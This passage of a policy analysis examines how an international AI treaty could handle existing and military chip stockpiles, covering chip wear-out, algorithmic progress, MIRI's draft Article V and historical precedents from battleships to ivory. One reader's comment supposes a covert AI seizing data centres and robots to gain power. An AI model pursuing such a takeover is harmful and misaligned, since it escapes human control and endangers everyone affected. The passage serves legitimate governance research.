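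Scher and colleagues' reply, that the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips, is stronger under their own treaty, which would dilute a hidden stockpile much less than Plan A would. Their treaty would let the governing council cap chip production at roughly the number needed to replace ageing chips and modestly expand approved uses. It would also stop large training runs everywhere, so a covert project would be competing with developers who had agreed not to do them.

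The AI Futures Project member who discussed this point conceded much of it. Under Plan A, 100,000 hidden GPUs would not confer much geostrategic advantage, but they might if governments had dismantled the chip industry and halted AI development. The member imagined a covert project that had improved its algorithms ten- to a hundredfold between 2030 and 2040 and was a few years from automating AI research, while negotiations over how to restart AI development safely dragged on. Most of the dispute is therefore about which treaty governments would sign. Dilution is a good reason to worry less about old chips only if the treaty lets monitored computing capacity keep growing.

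Another reader pointed out that growth also has a drawback. If a covert project built a smarter AI than anyone else has, in a world full of data centres and robots it could try to take over some of them and become powerful quickly. In a world that had given up advanced chips, it would have to build its own industry first, and other countries would probably notice.

The purpose of destroying chips under a treaty would be to lengthen what Scher and colleagues call breakout time, the time between a state's decision to build superintelligence and its success. They estimate that if governments decommissioned existing chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. A state with a hidden stockpile would already have part of that infrastructure, so the stockpile would matter more if the treaty destroyed more chips.

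### How quickly chips wear out

Estimates of how long accelerators last vary widely, partly because people define lifespan differently. In Fortune (2026), an analyst named Brightman calculated that an H100 earned $36,000 in its second year but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth, and put the economic life of AI hardware at about three years. Fortune also reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has told shareholders that the company's chips, servers and networking equipment have a useful life of five to six years. Both figures describe how long hardware is worth its costs to a company. A military that keeps chips for an emergency does not need them to make a profit, so the relevant measure for its stockpile is how many chips still work.

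*How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) quotes David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, as saying that about 9 percent of GPUs fail each year. The article puts the physical life of an AI chip at five to ten years. TrendForce describes a calculation that gives the same 9 percent failure rate, based on records from Meta's Llama 3 training run. In 54 days, faults in GPUs or their memory interrupted the run 220 times, equivalent to about 1.3 percent of the 16,384 chips, or 9 percent over a full year. Operators can often reset a faulty GPU and put it back to work, so the permanent losses may well have been lower.

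The Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had 18,688 GPUs, which lasted an average of about 2.8 years before failing. *GATE* uses this record to assume a loss of roughly 30 percent a year. That rate is probably too high for a modern stockpile, because some of Titan's GPUs failed much earlier than expected and the replacements installed in 2017 lasted considerably longer.

Goedecke, a software engineer, collected evidence of longer chip lifetimes. Google has reported running eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, the generation before the H100. Goedecke also cites an anonymous commenter who described an academic cluster that had lost fewer than 20 percent of its GPUs in six years, or under 4 percent a year. This evidence is thin, but large companies have good records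 of their own hardware, and Amazon's statement would be hard to reconcile with losses on Titan's scale.

Heavy use shortens a chip's life. Tom's Hardware reported a claim that data-centre GPUs last only one to three years. The claim came from a self-described AI architect at Google's parent company, whose identity the site could not verify, and who also said that owners could prolong a GPU's life by using it less. A state that stored its chips for later should therefore lose fewer of them than one that ran them in a busy data centre.

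Failures also reduce what a working cluster can do. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) examined two and a half years of errors on Delta, a research supercomputer with A100 and H100 chips, and projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to cope with GPU failures. At the upper end, a covert project with 120,000 chips could rely on only 100,000 at a time. If inspectors were tracking all new production, the project could not easily buy replacements and might have to take parts from its own broken machines.

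### Ageing and algorithmic progress together

The number of working chips matters less if training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite 2024 research by Ho and colleagues, which found that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen about threefold each year. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP can therefore produce a model that would have taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year earlier.

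A simple model combines this progress with the loss of chips. Effective capacity here means the stockpile's computing power measured by what it could have achieved with the algorithms of the starting year:

effective capacity after *t* years = starting capacity × (yearly survival × yearly algorithmic gain)ᵗ

Suppose that each year 90 percent of the chips survive and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective capacity then grows by a factor of 0.9 × 3, or 2.7, a year. After three years the state has lost 27 percent of its chips, but the rest can do almost 20 times as much as the original stockpile could. A stockpile of 100,000 H100e that initially needed 290 days for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP could then produce an equally capable model in about 15 days.

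The table shows effective capacity after three years as a multiple of its starting value. The three survival rates roughly match the academic cluster, the estimates of 9 percent yearly failure, and the record from Titan.

| Yearly algorithmic gain | 96% of chips survive each year | 90% survive | 70% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× (the cited trend) | 24 | 20 | 9 |
| 1.7× (half that pace) | 4.6 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
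| 1.1× | 1.2 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| None | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.34 |

At the cited pace of research, the stockpile becomes much more capable even if its chips fail as quickly as Titan's. If 90 percent of the chips survive each year, capacity grows as long as algorithms improve by more than about 11 percent a year, and if only 70 percent survive, the threshold rises to about 43 percent. Uncertainty about chip lifetimes therefore matters much less than uncertainty about research, unless a treaty slows research almost to a halt.

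An owner could finish a large training run sooner by waiting to start it. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP on 10,000 H100e would take eight years, which nobody would attempt. If the owner stored the chips for two years while researchers elsewhere improved the algorithms, training an equally capable model would then take about 13 months, even if 10 percent of the chips failed each year. The total, including storage, would be just over three years. A stockpile that seems too small to be dangerous when a treaty begins could therefore become dangerous later.

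In the same model, both sides of the dilution dispute can be right about the same chips. If the world's stock grows 2.25-fold a year for three years while a hidden stockpile loses 10 percent of its chips each year, the stockpile's share of the world's chips falls about 16-fold. Over the same period, threefold yearly progress in algorithms makes the stockpile almost 20 times as capable, even after those losses. Other developers get the better algorithms too, so the owner falls further behind the leaders while becoming able to train models that were previously out of reach.

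The calculation assumes that new algorithms work as well on old chips as on new ones, but they may need more memory than older chips have, or number formats that older chips don't support. Bader thinks that a GPU is useful for training for only 18 to 24 months, and then for running models for about another five years. Chips would also fail more often as they neared the end of their physical life, so projecting the table far beyond three years would be unwise. On the other hand, the threefold gain applies to training, and the cost of running models has been falling much faster. The price per fragment drops by about 98 percent a year, according to Astral Codex Ten, while the price of computing power drops by only 30 percent. Better software probably explains a good deal of the difference, though competition and smaller profit margins may explain some of it.

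### If research slows down

If algorithms stopped improving, attrition would slowly make the stockpile less capable. If 90 percent of the chips survived each year, half would be gone after six and a half years and about 65 percent after ten. The 35,000 H100e left from an original 100,000 could still complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day, but a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than two years. Attrition would therefore do little to protect a limit as low as the one Scher and colleagues propose, although it could eventually make the largest runs impractical.

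Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban or control research on more efficient training methods, because otherwise the largest cluster it could safely leave unmonitored would shrink threefold each year. Their limit of 16 H100e would then have to fall to about 5 after one year and to less than one after three. They expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous too, and they think monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible.

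Plan A slows algorithmic research through regulation and lets AI improve mainly through more computing power, partly because ideas, unlike data centres, can leak to a covert project. It also requires companies to publish their methods, which gives a covert project direct access to them. The AI Futures Project accepts this because companies have less reason to fund discoveries that their competitors can use immediately. A member of the scenario's team has since agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators.

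A reader in the project's discussion doubted that this kind of regulation could slow progress by more than half, since regulators would have few staff and a vague improvement in one country's models would rarely justify a diplomatic crisis. If progress continued at half the usual pace, a hidden stockpile with 90 percent survival would still become almost four times as capable in three years. Another participant attributed about 90 percent of algorithmic progress to large-scale computing. If that is right, a small covert project would make few discoveries and would depend on what others published.

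An average rate of progress can also be misleading, because progress sometimes comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for training 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery during a treaty could make a stockpile of 14,000 H100e as capable as one of 100,000 had been before it, and inspectors looking for hidden chips would see no sign of the change.

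## What could a treaty say about existing chips?

A treaty could exempt existing chips from all its rules, require governments to buy or destroy them, or do something in between. The most detailed published draft, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has no grandfather clause for chips and no exception for armed forces. Owners would keep their chips, but every cluster above 16 H100 equivalents would have to be registered and opened to inspectors within about four months.

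Exempting military chips would make a treaty easier to ratify, but it could leave a state with enough unmonitored computing power to exceed MIRI's training limit in less than a day.

### Exempting old chips

The loosest rule would exempt every chip that a state held on the cutoff date. An army would not have to do or report anything, so all of its existing accelerators would stay untracked. Some new ones might too, because a smuggled chip looks the same as one bought legally before the cutoff. Inspectors who found an unregistered cluster would have to prove when the owner acquired it. States would also have a strong reason to stockpile chips before the cutoff.

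A treaty could instead exempt old chips only if their owners declared them. A defence ministry would report how many chips it had, of what type and perhaps where, but the treaty would not cover how it used them. Any undeclared chip would be a violation, no matter when the owner bought it. States would give up fairly little by declaring honestly, since declared chips would stay free of other rules. Some might still hide chips because a list of locations could help an enemy choose targets. Others might declare chips they did not have, then fill the gaps with smuggled ones later. Requiring serial numbers would make that harder.

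A stricter version would add a freeze. The military could keep using its registered chips but could not sell, move or replace them, so the exempt stock could only shrink. The military would be stuck with ageing hardware that it could not move out of an enemy's reach in a crisis. It would also have reason to repair old machines with parts from broken ones, or to give new chips old serial numbers. Its use of the registered chips would remain unmonitored, and at the recent pace of algorithmic research even a shrinking stock would become more capable every year.

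The exemption could also expire after a few years, which would give the military time to finish projects and prepare for inspectors. This could be more than a small concession even if chips typically last only a few years, as If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, says in its notes on an earlier version of the draft. Those years might be the dangerous ones, because at the recent pace of research, 50,000 H100e could do after three years what nearly a million could have done at the start, even after normal losses. An owner would also be tempted to finish any prohibited work before the deadline and then ask for an extension.

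### Monitoring, moving or buying them

Under the next option, owners keep their chips and inspectors monitor what the chips do. A military would have to either admit foreign inspectors and their equipment or accept controls on the chips themselves.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes one such control, offline licensing. A regulator gives each chip a budget of operations, and the chip's firmware counts them. When the budget runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner gets a new licence. The licence can arrive on a physical device, so the method works on classified machines with no internet connection. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a firmware update could add offline licensing to existing chips within a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low, so a government that wanted to defeat it probably could.

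A tougher design would seal each chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that monitors everything the chip does. Engineers could in principle fit such boxes to existing chips, but the design needs several more years of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that many mechanisms across the field were still concepts or early designs, and far fewer were ready to use. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft, think retrofitting could take one to two years once the technology exists and governments know where the chips are. Until then, monitoring military chips mostly relies on people, cameras and sensors on site.

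Monitoring misses undeclared chips and clusters below the treaty's size threshold, which gives a military a reason to move its most secret work onto them. But it also gives states a reason to join, because members may keep and use their accelerators, while under MIRI's draft they would refuse to sell any to non-members.

Compulsory consolidation would also require owners to move their chips into a small number of declared facilities, so inspectors wouldn't have to watch thousands of sites. This would make the chips easier to attack, which Scher and colleagues count as an advantage because a state is less likely to break the treaty if others could quickly disable its chips. The earlier notes on If Anyone Builds It refer more bluntly to destroying them. The risk of attack would presumably give generals a reason to keep some chips elsewhere, or to split them into clusters just below the reporting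 threshold.

The strictest option is for governments to buy the chips or destroy them. A military would lose the capability altogether. Only hidden chips would remain, and they would become more valuable because nobody else would have any. Scher and colleagues considered requiring destruction to lengthen breakout time. Because they think monitoring is feasible, they decided the benefit was not clearly worth losing every safe use of the chips.

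Their draft allows for voluntary buybacks. Governments could buy chips and install them in monitored facilities, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips there. They could also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them. Scher and colleagues rate these programmes as very useful for finding domestic clusters of about 100 H100e or fewer, but only somewhat useful for checking on other countries. A defence ministry that wants a secret reserve will not sell its chips, even if a buyback appeals to a laboratory with spare servers.

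The cost depends on how many chips a government has to buy. MIRI's 2025 figure for 16 H100s is $500,000, or about $31,000 each, and the newer racks discussed earlier cost about $20,000 per H100e. At those prices, 50,000 H100e would cost between $1 billion and $1.6 billion, which is modest for a large defence budget. Buying the 15.7 million H100e that the biggest American companies own would cost roughly $300 billion to $500 billion. Used chips would be cheaper, but owners might demand compensation for lost business.

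### Article V of MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft combines monitoring with consolidation, mainly in Article V. The article applies to "covered chip clusters", sets of AI chips with more than 16 H100e of capacity.

Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 H100e so that a prohibited training run would take too long on any unmonitored cluster, about two years by their estimate. A run just large enough to require approval would take only about a week. Few private individuals own 16 H100e, which MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, compares to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. A lower threshold would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. They still say the threshold might have to fall to 8.

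The definition covers chips in the same place even if they aren't connected, so a military warehouse of boxed accelerators counts. It also has a separate memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s, to make it harder to spread a training run across many small clusters. This limit would cover far more Chinese hardware than the limit on speed. An H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e but commonly has 96 gigabytes of memory, so 14 of them would exceed the memory limit with about 2 H100e of computing capacity.

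The draft also prevents a state from halving or doubling its declared capacity by choosing a different number format. It measures a chip by multiplying its speed by the number of bits in each input. An H100 scores 15,824, which is 989 trillion operations per second times 16 bits. In 8-bit arithmetic, it runs about twice as fast on inputs half as long, so its score stays about the same.

Taken literally, the definition would cover some weapons depots. If each drone carries a module with 7 percent of an H100's speed, a hangar with about 230 drones would exceed 16 H100e. Scher and colleagues probably did not intend this, and they leave a more precise definition of an AI chip to an annex.

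States would have 120 days from entry into force to find every covered cluster and move it into a declared facility. These facilities should be easy for inspectors to reach, for example within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. Most data centres with more than 10,000 H100e could stay where they are once their owners had added security and monitoring equipment. Clusters below 1,000 H100e, such as the Naval Postgraduate School's new rack at roughly 180 H100e, would generally have to move to a larger site, where their owners could still use them remotely.

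An appendix to the draft gives a different timetable. Governments would register clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would have until the second year, far longer than 120 days, to find clusters of 16 to 100 H100e. The delay would affect relatively few chips, because most capacity is in large data centres. But Scher and colleagues warn in their notes on Article V that a staged approach gives states more opportunities to hide chips. A military could use the delay to divide a larger stock into clusters of 16 to 100 H100e. Article V forbids this, but the splitting would still have to be detected.

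**The register.** Within the same 120 days, each state would submit a register of its covered clusters to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the treaty. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the network connections between them. States would update it at least every 90 days. The draft also requires continuous monitoring, because a register can show that chips are missing but not how they have been used. Ten thousand H100e could complete a prohibited run in three days and be back in their racks long before the next update.

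**Transfers.** Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within their own country, and wait for the agency's approval. Inspectors could watch the move. In an emergency that threatened safety or security, a state could move the chips first and report it as soon as practicable. Armed forces would want that exception in a war and would be the owners best able to abuse it.

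**Broken chips.** The draft counts a broken or surplus chip as a working one until the agency certifies its destruction. Owners could not destroy chips without supervision or salvage parts without permission. Without this rule, a state could report that chips had failed and move them elsewhere. If inspectors considered a 10 percent yearly failure rate normal, a military with 50,000 chips could remove 5,000 from the register in the first year without arousing suspicion.

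### Military sites and older models

None of the draft's fifteen articles exempts military chips, but Article VII allows less intrusive inspections at sites that are sensitive for national security. A military data centre might have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors than a commercial one.

Scher and colleagues expect some armed forces and intelligence agencies to want no monitoring at all. They accept that a military computer may exceed 16 H100e and have nothing to do with AI. A machine like El Capitan might be an example. They still insist on checking that such computers aren't used for prohibited training. They also concede that treating some sites more leniently could weaken the agreement if other members thought this was unfair.

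Two other provisions would worry a defence ministry. If inspectors could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The draft also lists remote shutdown as a possible monitoring method, which would let the treaty's Executive Council disable chips it could not check. The council's only members at first would be the United States and China.

The draft treaty has no military exemption, but its two most powerful members could have part of one in practice. The council decides by consensus, so either government could block a challenge inspection of its own bases, while a smaller country would have no such veto.

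The draft is more lenient towards old AI models. People could keep running models that predate the treaty, whatever their size, but the limit on training them further is 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new model. For example, an army could keep its existing intelligence-analysis model and adapt it to new material, but could not train it into a much more capable one. This is a true grandfather clause, and the lower training limit is meant to stop people from exploiting it.

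### How other drafts differ

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a draft treaty that would ban the "civilian or military" development, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. It has no exception for existing models, so states would apparently have to give up many of the models in use today.

Miotti's draft is much less specific about chips. States would report the amount and location of "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, and the system would have to make it possible to detect secret facilities. The draft does not define a large concentration or set a deadline, and it leaves the rules for outside investigators to later negotiations. A military could not claim an exemption, but it could argue for years about whether its cluster was large enough to report.

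*Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, focuses on how chips are used. Aguirre would cap the computing power used to train and run AI, and require reports above 10²⁵ FLOP of training or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second of operation, roughly the rated speed of 1,000 H100s. Rules of this kind make a grandfather clause for chips unnecessary, because they prohibit the same training runs on old and new hardware. They are harder to enforce, because a chip in storage does nothing that would trigger a report, and inspectors might learn about it only after its owner had started using it.

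Al Ramiah and colleagues propose giving each powerful chip an identity when it is made and recording each change of owner in a central registry. Chips already in use were made without this identity, so the proposal would have to cover them through retrofits, firmware licences and audits of the data centres that hold them. It has no separate rule for military chips.

The proposal also includes production quotas, which governments could adjust in response to existing stockpiles. Regulators could offset a large stock of old chips by allowing fewer new ones, without taking any from their owners. But states that expected a larger declared stockpile to reduce their quota would have a reason to report fewer chips than they had.

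MIRI's draft is the only one of the four with a size threshold, a deadline and a procedure for existing chips. It may look harsher than the others partly because these details make its drawbacks easier to see.

### An example with a million chips

Suppose a state has 1 million H100e, of which 50,000 belong to its armed forces. The table compares a full exemption for all existing chips, a frozen register for military chips with monitoring for civilian ones, and MIRI's Article V. The training times assume that the unmonitored chips form one fast cluster and achieve 40 percent of their rated speed.

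| Rule | Capacity on the register | Capacity whose use nobody monitors | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | None | 1 million H100e | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| Frozen military register | 1 million H100e | 50,000 H100e | 14 hours | 59 days |
| Article V, if the state complies | Nearly 1 million H100e | Separate sets of up to 16 H100e | 5 years | 500 years |

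Under the full exemption, it makes no difference which chips are military, because the government can borrow or requisition civilian ones without inspectors knowing.

The frozen register leaves only 5 percent of the state's capacity exempt, which is a large improvement if the aim is to preserve a rough balance between countries. It helps much less if the aim is to enforce a fixed training limit. If a tenth of the exempt chips fail each year, the military still has about 29,500 H100e after five years, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a day. The state could also transfer civilian chips to the defence ministry before the freeze. Transferring 200,000 H100e would make a quarter of its capacity exempt.

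Article V leaves no large cluster unmonitored if the state is honest. A state that wanted to run a prohibited project would have to hide chips and risk being caught, but it would not need to hide many. A tenth of the military stock, or 5,000 H100e, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six days. Those chips make up half a percent of the national total, so inspectors would need a very accurate count to notice that they were missing.

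### Should military chips be exempt?

The best argument for an exemption is that a treaty without one may never enter into force. In the United States, 34 senators can block ratification if all 100 vote, and many would object to Chinese inspectors at a weapons laboratory. China would probably be no more willing to admit American inspectors. If the realistic alternative is no treaty, a treaty that exempts military chips is a considerable gain, because it still places 950,000 H100e under monitoring in the example above.

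Defence ministries also have practical reasons to object. Some of their chips simulate nuclear weapons or analyse intelligence, and an inspector who can tell what a computer is doing may learn more than the treaty requires. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their own plan. A military that depended on a foreign-approved licence could lose the use of its computers during a war. A state that declared its chips could also eventually lose them, because MIRI's treaty would require any state that left to give up its covered clusters or make them permanently unusable.

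Property rights are a weaker argument for exempting military chips than civilian ones. Companies bought their accelerators legally and can fairly complain if the rules change afterwards. The US government can take private property for public use if it pays compensation, as the Fifth Amendment requires, and Scher and colleagues suggest using that power to consolidate chips. A company whose chips the government moved or destroyed would have a stronger claim than one that only had to admit inspectors. But the government owns the chips in its military computers and does not have to compensate itself. Property rights would therefore matter mainly for contractors and for cloud companies that serve the armed forces.

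The main argument against an exemption is that the exempt chips could do what the treaty is meant to prevent. Fifty thousand H100e are a small share of the world's stock but more than enough to exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Rivals would also worry more about military chips than about most others. *Keep the Future Human* argues that governments which saw a rival approaching human-level AI would be highly motivated to obtain the same capability or destroy the rival's. If both sides had exempt clusters, each would have to guess how the other was using its chips, and the treaty would remove little of the pressure to race.

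An exemption would also be hard to limit to military chips. Governments could move civilian chips into the military category, however the treaty defined it. If exempt chips did not have to be declared, a government could excuse almost any hidden cluster that inspectors found by saying it belonged to the army. The exemption would then weaken the rules for civilian chips as well.

Most of the military's objections concern inspection and are less persuasive against a confidential count. Knowing that a rival has 50,000 H100e reveals little about what it does with them, although a list of exact locations would be more sensitive. A treaty could therefore require armed forces to declare all their chips, while states negotiate separately over how closely the chips may be inspected. MIRI's draft moves partway towards this by allowing different methods at sensitive sites, but leaves open whether these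 less intrusive methods could distinguish a prohibited training run from a weapons simulation.

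## How did earlier agreements treat stocks that already existed?

Governments have had to decide how to treat existing battleships, nuclear material, chemical weapons, ivory and machine guns. Exemptions worked best when officials had a list of the exempt items, and worst when they had to judge an item's age. Formal talks on a treaty banning new production of nuclear material never began. In recent years, this was largely because Pakistan would not accept a ban that ignored India's existing stock.

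Scher and colleagues cite the naval and chemical agreements as precedents for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. They add that a precedent shows only that governments can agree to such a rule and carry it out, not that the rule will have the intended effect.

### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning or building more battleships than they could comfortably afford. In November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by specifying which ships each navy should scrap. The resulting treaty, reproduced in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), names the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) that each of five powers could keep. With a few exceptions, the three largest navies had to dispose of all their others, built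 or under construction.

New Zealand's delegate, Salmond (1922), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, gave these totals:

| Power | Ships kept | Tonnage kept | Ships given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 20 (over 400,000 tons) |
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 30 (845,740 tons) |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 18 (over 400,000 tons) |
| France | 10 | 221,170 | None |
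| Italy | 10 | 182,800 | None |

Fifteen of the American ships were still under construction, and Washington had already spent $332 million on them.

The treaty also defined scrapping. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, a navy had to remove a condemned ship's guns, ammunition and fire-control instruments, along with either its side armour and conning tower or its engines. Within eighteen months it had to sink the ship or break it up, though each navy could keep one as a target. The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so the powers could largely rely on watching each other. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, navies scrapped their ships exactly as the treaty required.

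A navy could generally replace a ship 20 years after its completion, as long as it stayed within a cap on total tonnage. It had to tell the other powers which ship it was replacing and how large the new one would be. To stop navies from refitting old ships until they were effectively new, the treaty limited extra protection against aircraft and submarines to 3,000 tons per ship and barred the three largest navies from fitting bigger guns.

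According to Salmond, negotiators based each navy's share on a rough estimate of its existing strength, rather than on its country's defence needs or wealth. This gave Britain and the United States equal fleets and Japan a fleet three fifths that size. Many Japanese admirals thought this too little, but Japan accepted it in return for a ban on new fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific, which would make it harder for the American fleet to fight near Japan.

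The sides also disagreed about which ships already existed. Hughes's plan treated the Japanese battleship *Mutsu* as unfinished and therefore due for scrapping, while Japanese newspapers insisted that it was already in commission. Japan kept it. To restore the ratio, the negotiators let the United States complete two ships that were about 90 percent finished and let Britain build two new ones, according to an official statement in the Taranaki Daily News's *Smaller Navies* (1921). In exchange, the United States would scrap two older ships and Britain four. A compute treaty would face many more cases near the cutoff, since between 4 and 8 million H100e were in transit, in storage or awaiting installation at the end of 2025.

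Competition moved to cruisers, because the Washington treaty limited their individual size but not their number. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a limit, but a further treaty in London in 1930 set one. According to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the London treaty also ordered the disposal of more battleships and used the Washington list to define which ones navies could keep.

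Each power could also convert two ships due to be scrapped into aircraft carriers, and the United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*. Salmond warned in 1922 that the treaty restricted the battleship while leaving aircraft, the most formidable threat to it, free to develop. Japan withdrew from the next round of naval talks in January 1936, and the Washington treaty lapsed at the end of that year.

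### Nuclear material

A fissile material cutoff treaty would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly called for negotiations in 1993. The following year, Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon consulted members of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva. The main debate was over whether the treaty should cover existing stocks, according to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2023).

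The Shannon mandate, agreed in 1995, called for a ban on producing fissile material for weapons but left states to raise the matter of existing stocks during the talks, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty* explains. More than thirty years later, those talks have not started. The Conference on Disarmament last agreed on a programme of work in 2009 but failed to carry it out, according to Dawn's *Pakistan unlikely to drop opposition to FMCT talks*.

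The recognised nuclear powers generally want a fissile material treaty to ban only new production. They would exempt even civilian material and material they have declared surplus to military needs, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty (FMCT) Fact Sheet* (2023). Such a treaty would change little for most of them, since the United States, Russia, Britain and France announced decades ago that they had stopped producing fissile material for weapons. India also wants existing stocks exempted. States without nuclear weapons tend to want the treaty to keep at least the civilian and surplus material out of weapons.

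Pakistan objects that a production ban would make India's lead permanent. Its ambassador Munir Akram said in a statement quoted by Mian and Nayyar that Pakistan could not "agree to freeze inequality". The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT* (2014) reports that a later ambassador, Zamir Akram, also objected to the exemption from nuclear trade restrictions that the United States and other suppliers had given India. Pakistan fears that importing fuel for power stations lets India use more of its own uranium for weapons.

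The objection also suits Pakistan, because both Pakistan and India still produce fissile material for weapons, and every year without a treaty gives Pakistan more time to catch up. Arms Control Today cited independent estimates when it questioned a Pakistani official about the claim that his country lagged behind. But the Government of Pakistan points out in a UN paper that several other states also think a treaty that ignores existing stocks would do nothing for disarmament.

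The proposed compromises resemble some of the options for chips. One draft that the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes would place only surplus material under international monitoring, so each military would decide how much to exempt. UNIDIR's *Taking Stock of the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty Process* (2024) suggests that states could be required to report their holdings. It also recommends controls on transfers between nuclear-armed states, because a state that stopped producing material could still get it from an ally.

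### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, does not exempt ordinary military stocks. A state must declare its chemical weapons within 30 days of the convention taking effect for it. States that joined at the start had ten years to destroy their weapons, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) observed the destruction.

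Eight states declared chemical weapons stocks, according to India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia declared roughly 40,000 metric tons and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. The other six had a few thousand metric tons between them. The OPCW verified the destruction of 72,304 metric tons in all.

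Russia and the United States, the two largest owners of chemical weapons, both missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten-year deadline for destroying them. Russia finished in 2017 with foreign funding, including more than €350 million from Germany, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Milestone along the way to disarmament*. The United States finished on 7 July 2023, when workers in Kentucky destroyed the last rocket filled with sarin, a nerve agent. This was 26 years after the convention took effect and less than three months before an extended deadline.

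The convention has gentler rules for weapons left over from earlier wars. Chemical weapons made before 1925 count as "old", but those made between 1925 and 1946 count only if they have decayed too much to use. A state has to declare old weapons it finds, but may dispose of those from before 1925 as toxic waste. It does not have to declare weapons that it buried on its own territory before 1977 and has not dug up, or that it dumped at sea before 1985. A state that abandoned weapons in another country without permission has to pay for their destruction, as Japan is doing in China. These exceptions mostly cover weapons that would be of little use to an army.

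Destroying the declared stocks did not eliminate weapons that governments had kept back. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. Inspectors kept finding traces of chemicals and evidence of work that Syria had not declared, and its government amended the declaration many times. International investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017, more than two years after the declared chemicals had left the country. Inspectors could begin visiting undeclared sites with the Syrian authorities' cooperation only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

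The United States also suspected Russia, Iran and Myanmar of keeping undeclared stocks, according to AFP's *US destroys its last chemical weapons* (2023). In March 2018, just over five months after Russia announced it had destroyed its last declared weapons, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent in England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

### Ivory

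CITES, the convention on international trade in endangered species, has controlled trade in listed animals and plants since 1975. Specimens acquired before the convention applied to them, such as the ivory keys on an old piano, do not need its ordinary permits if the exporting country issues a certificate.

CITES members found it hard to decide when the convention began to apply. According to a CITES document, a country that re-exported wildlife products could read "acquired" as "imported into my country before it became a Party", so the later a country joined, the more goods it could exempt. Members eventually chose the date on which CITES first listed the species. Their resolution, *Implementation of Article VII, paragraph 2, concerning 'pre-Convention specimens'*, also asks them to prevent excessive buying between a vote to ban most trade in a species and the date the ban takes effect.

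CITES first listed African elephants in the 1970s but allowed trade in their ivory with permits. When members moved towards a ban in 1989, dealers who had bought ivory legally stood to lose their export market. A draft resolution in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Trade of rare and endangered species in Hong Kong* (1989) proposed exempting African ivory that traders had acquired before the stricter listing, citing "fair treatment". It would have excluded any piece without a known date. Current American rules, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the requirements for a pre-Convention specimen?*, base the exemption on the date of the first listing, even if CITES later tightens the controls. The importing country must also accept the pre-Convention certificate, so it can reject doubtful claims.

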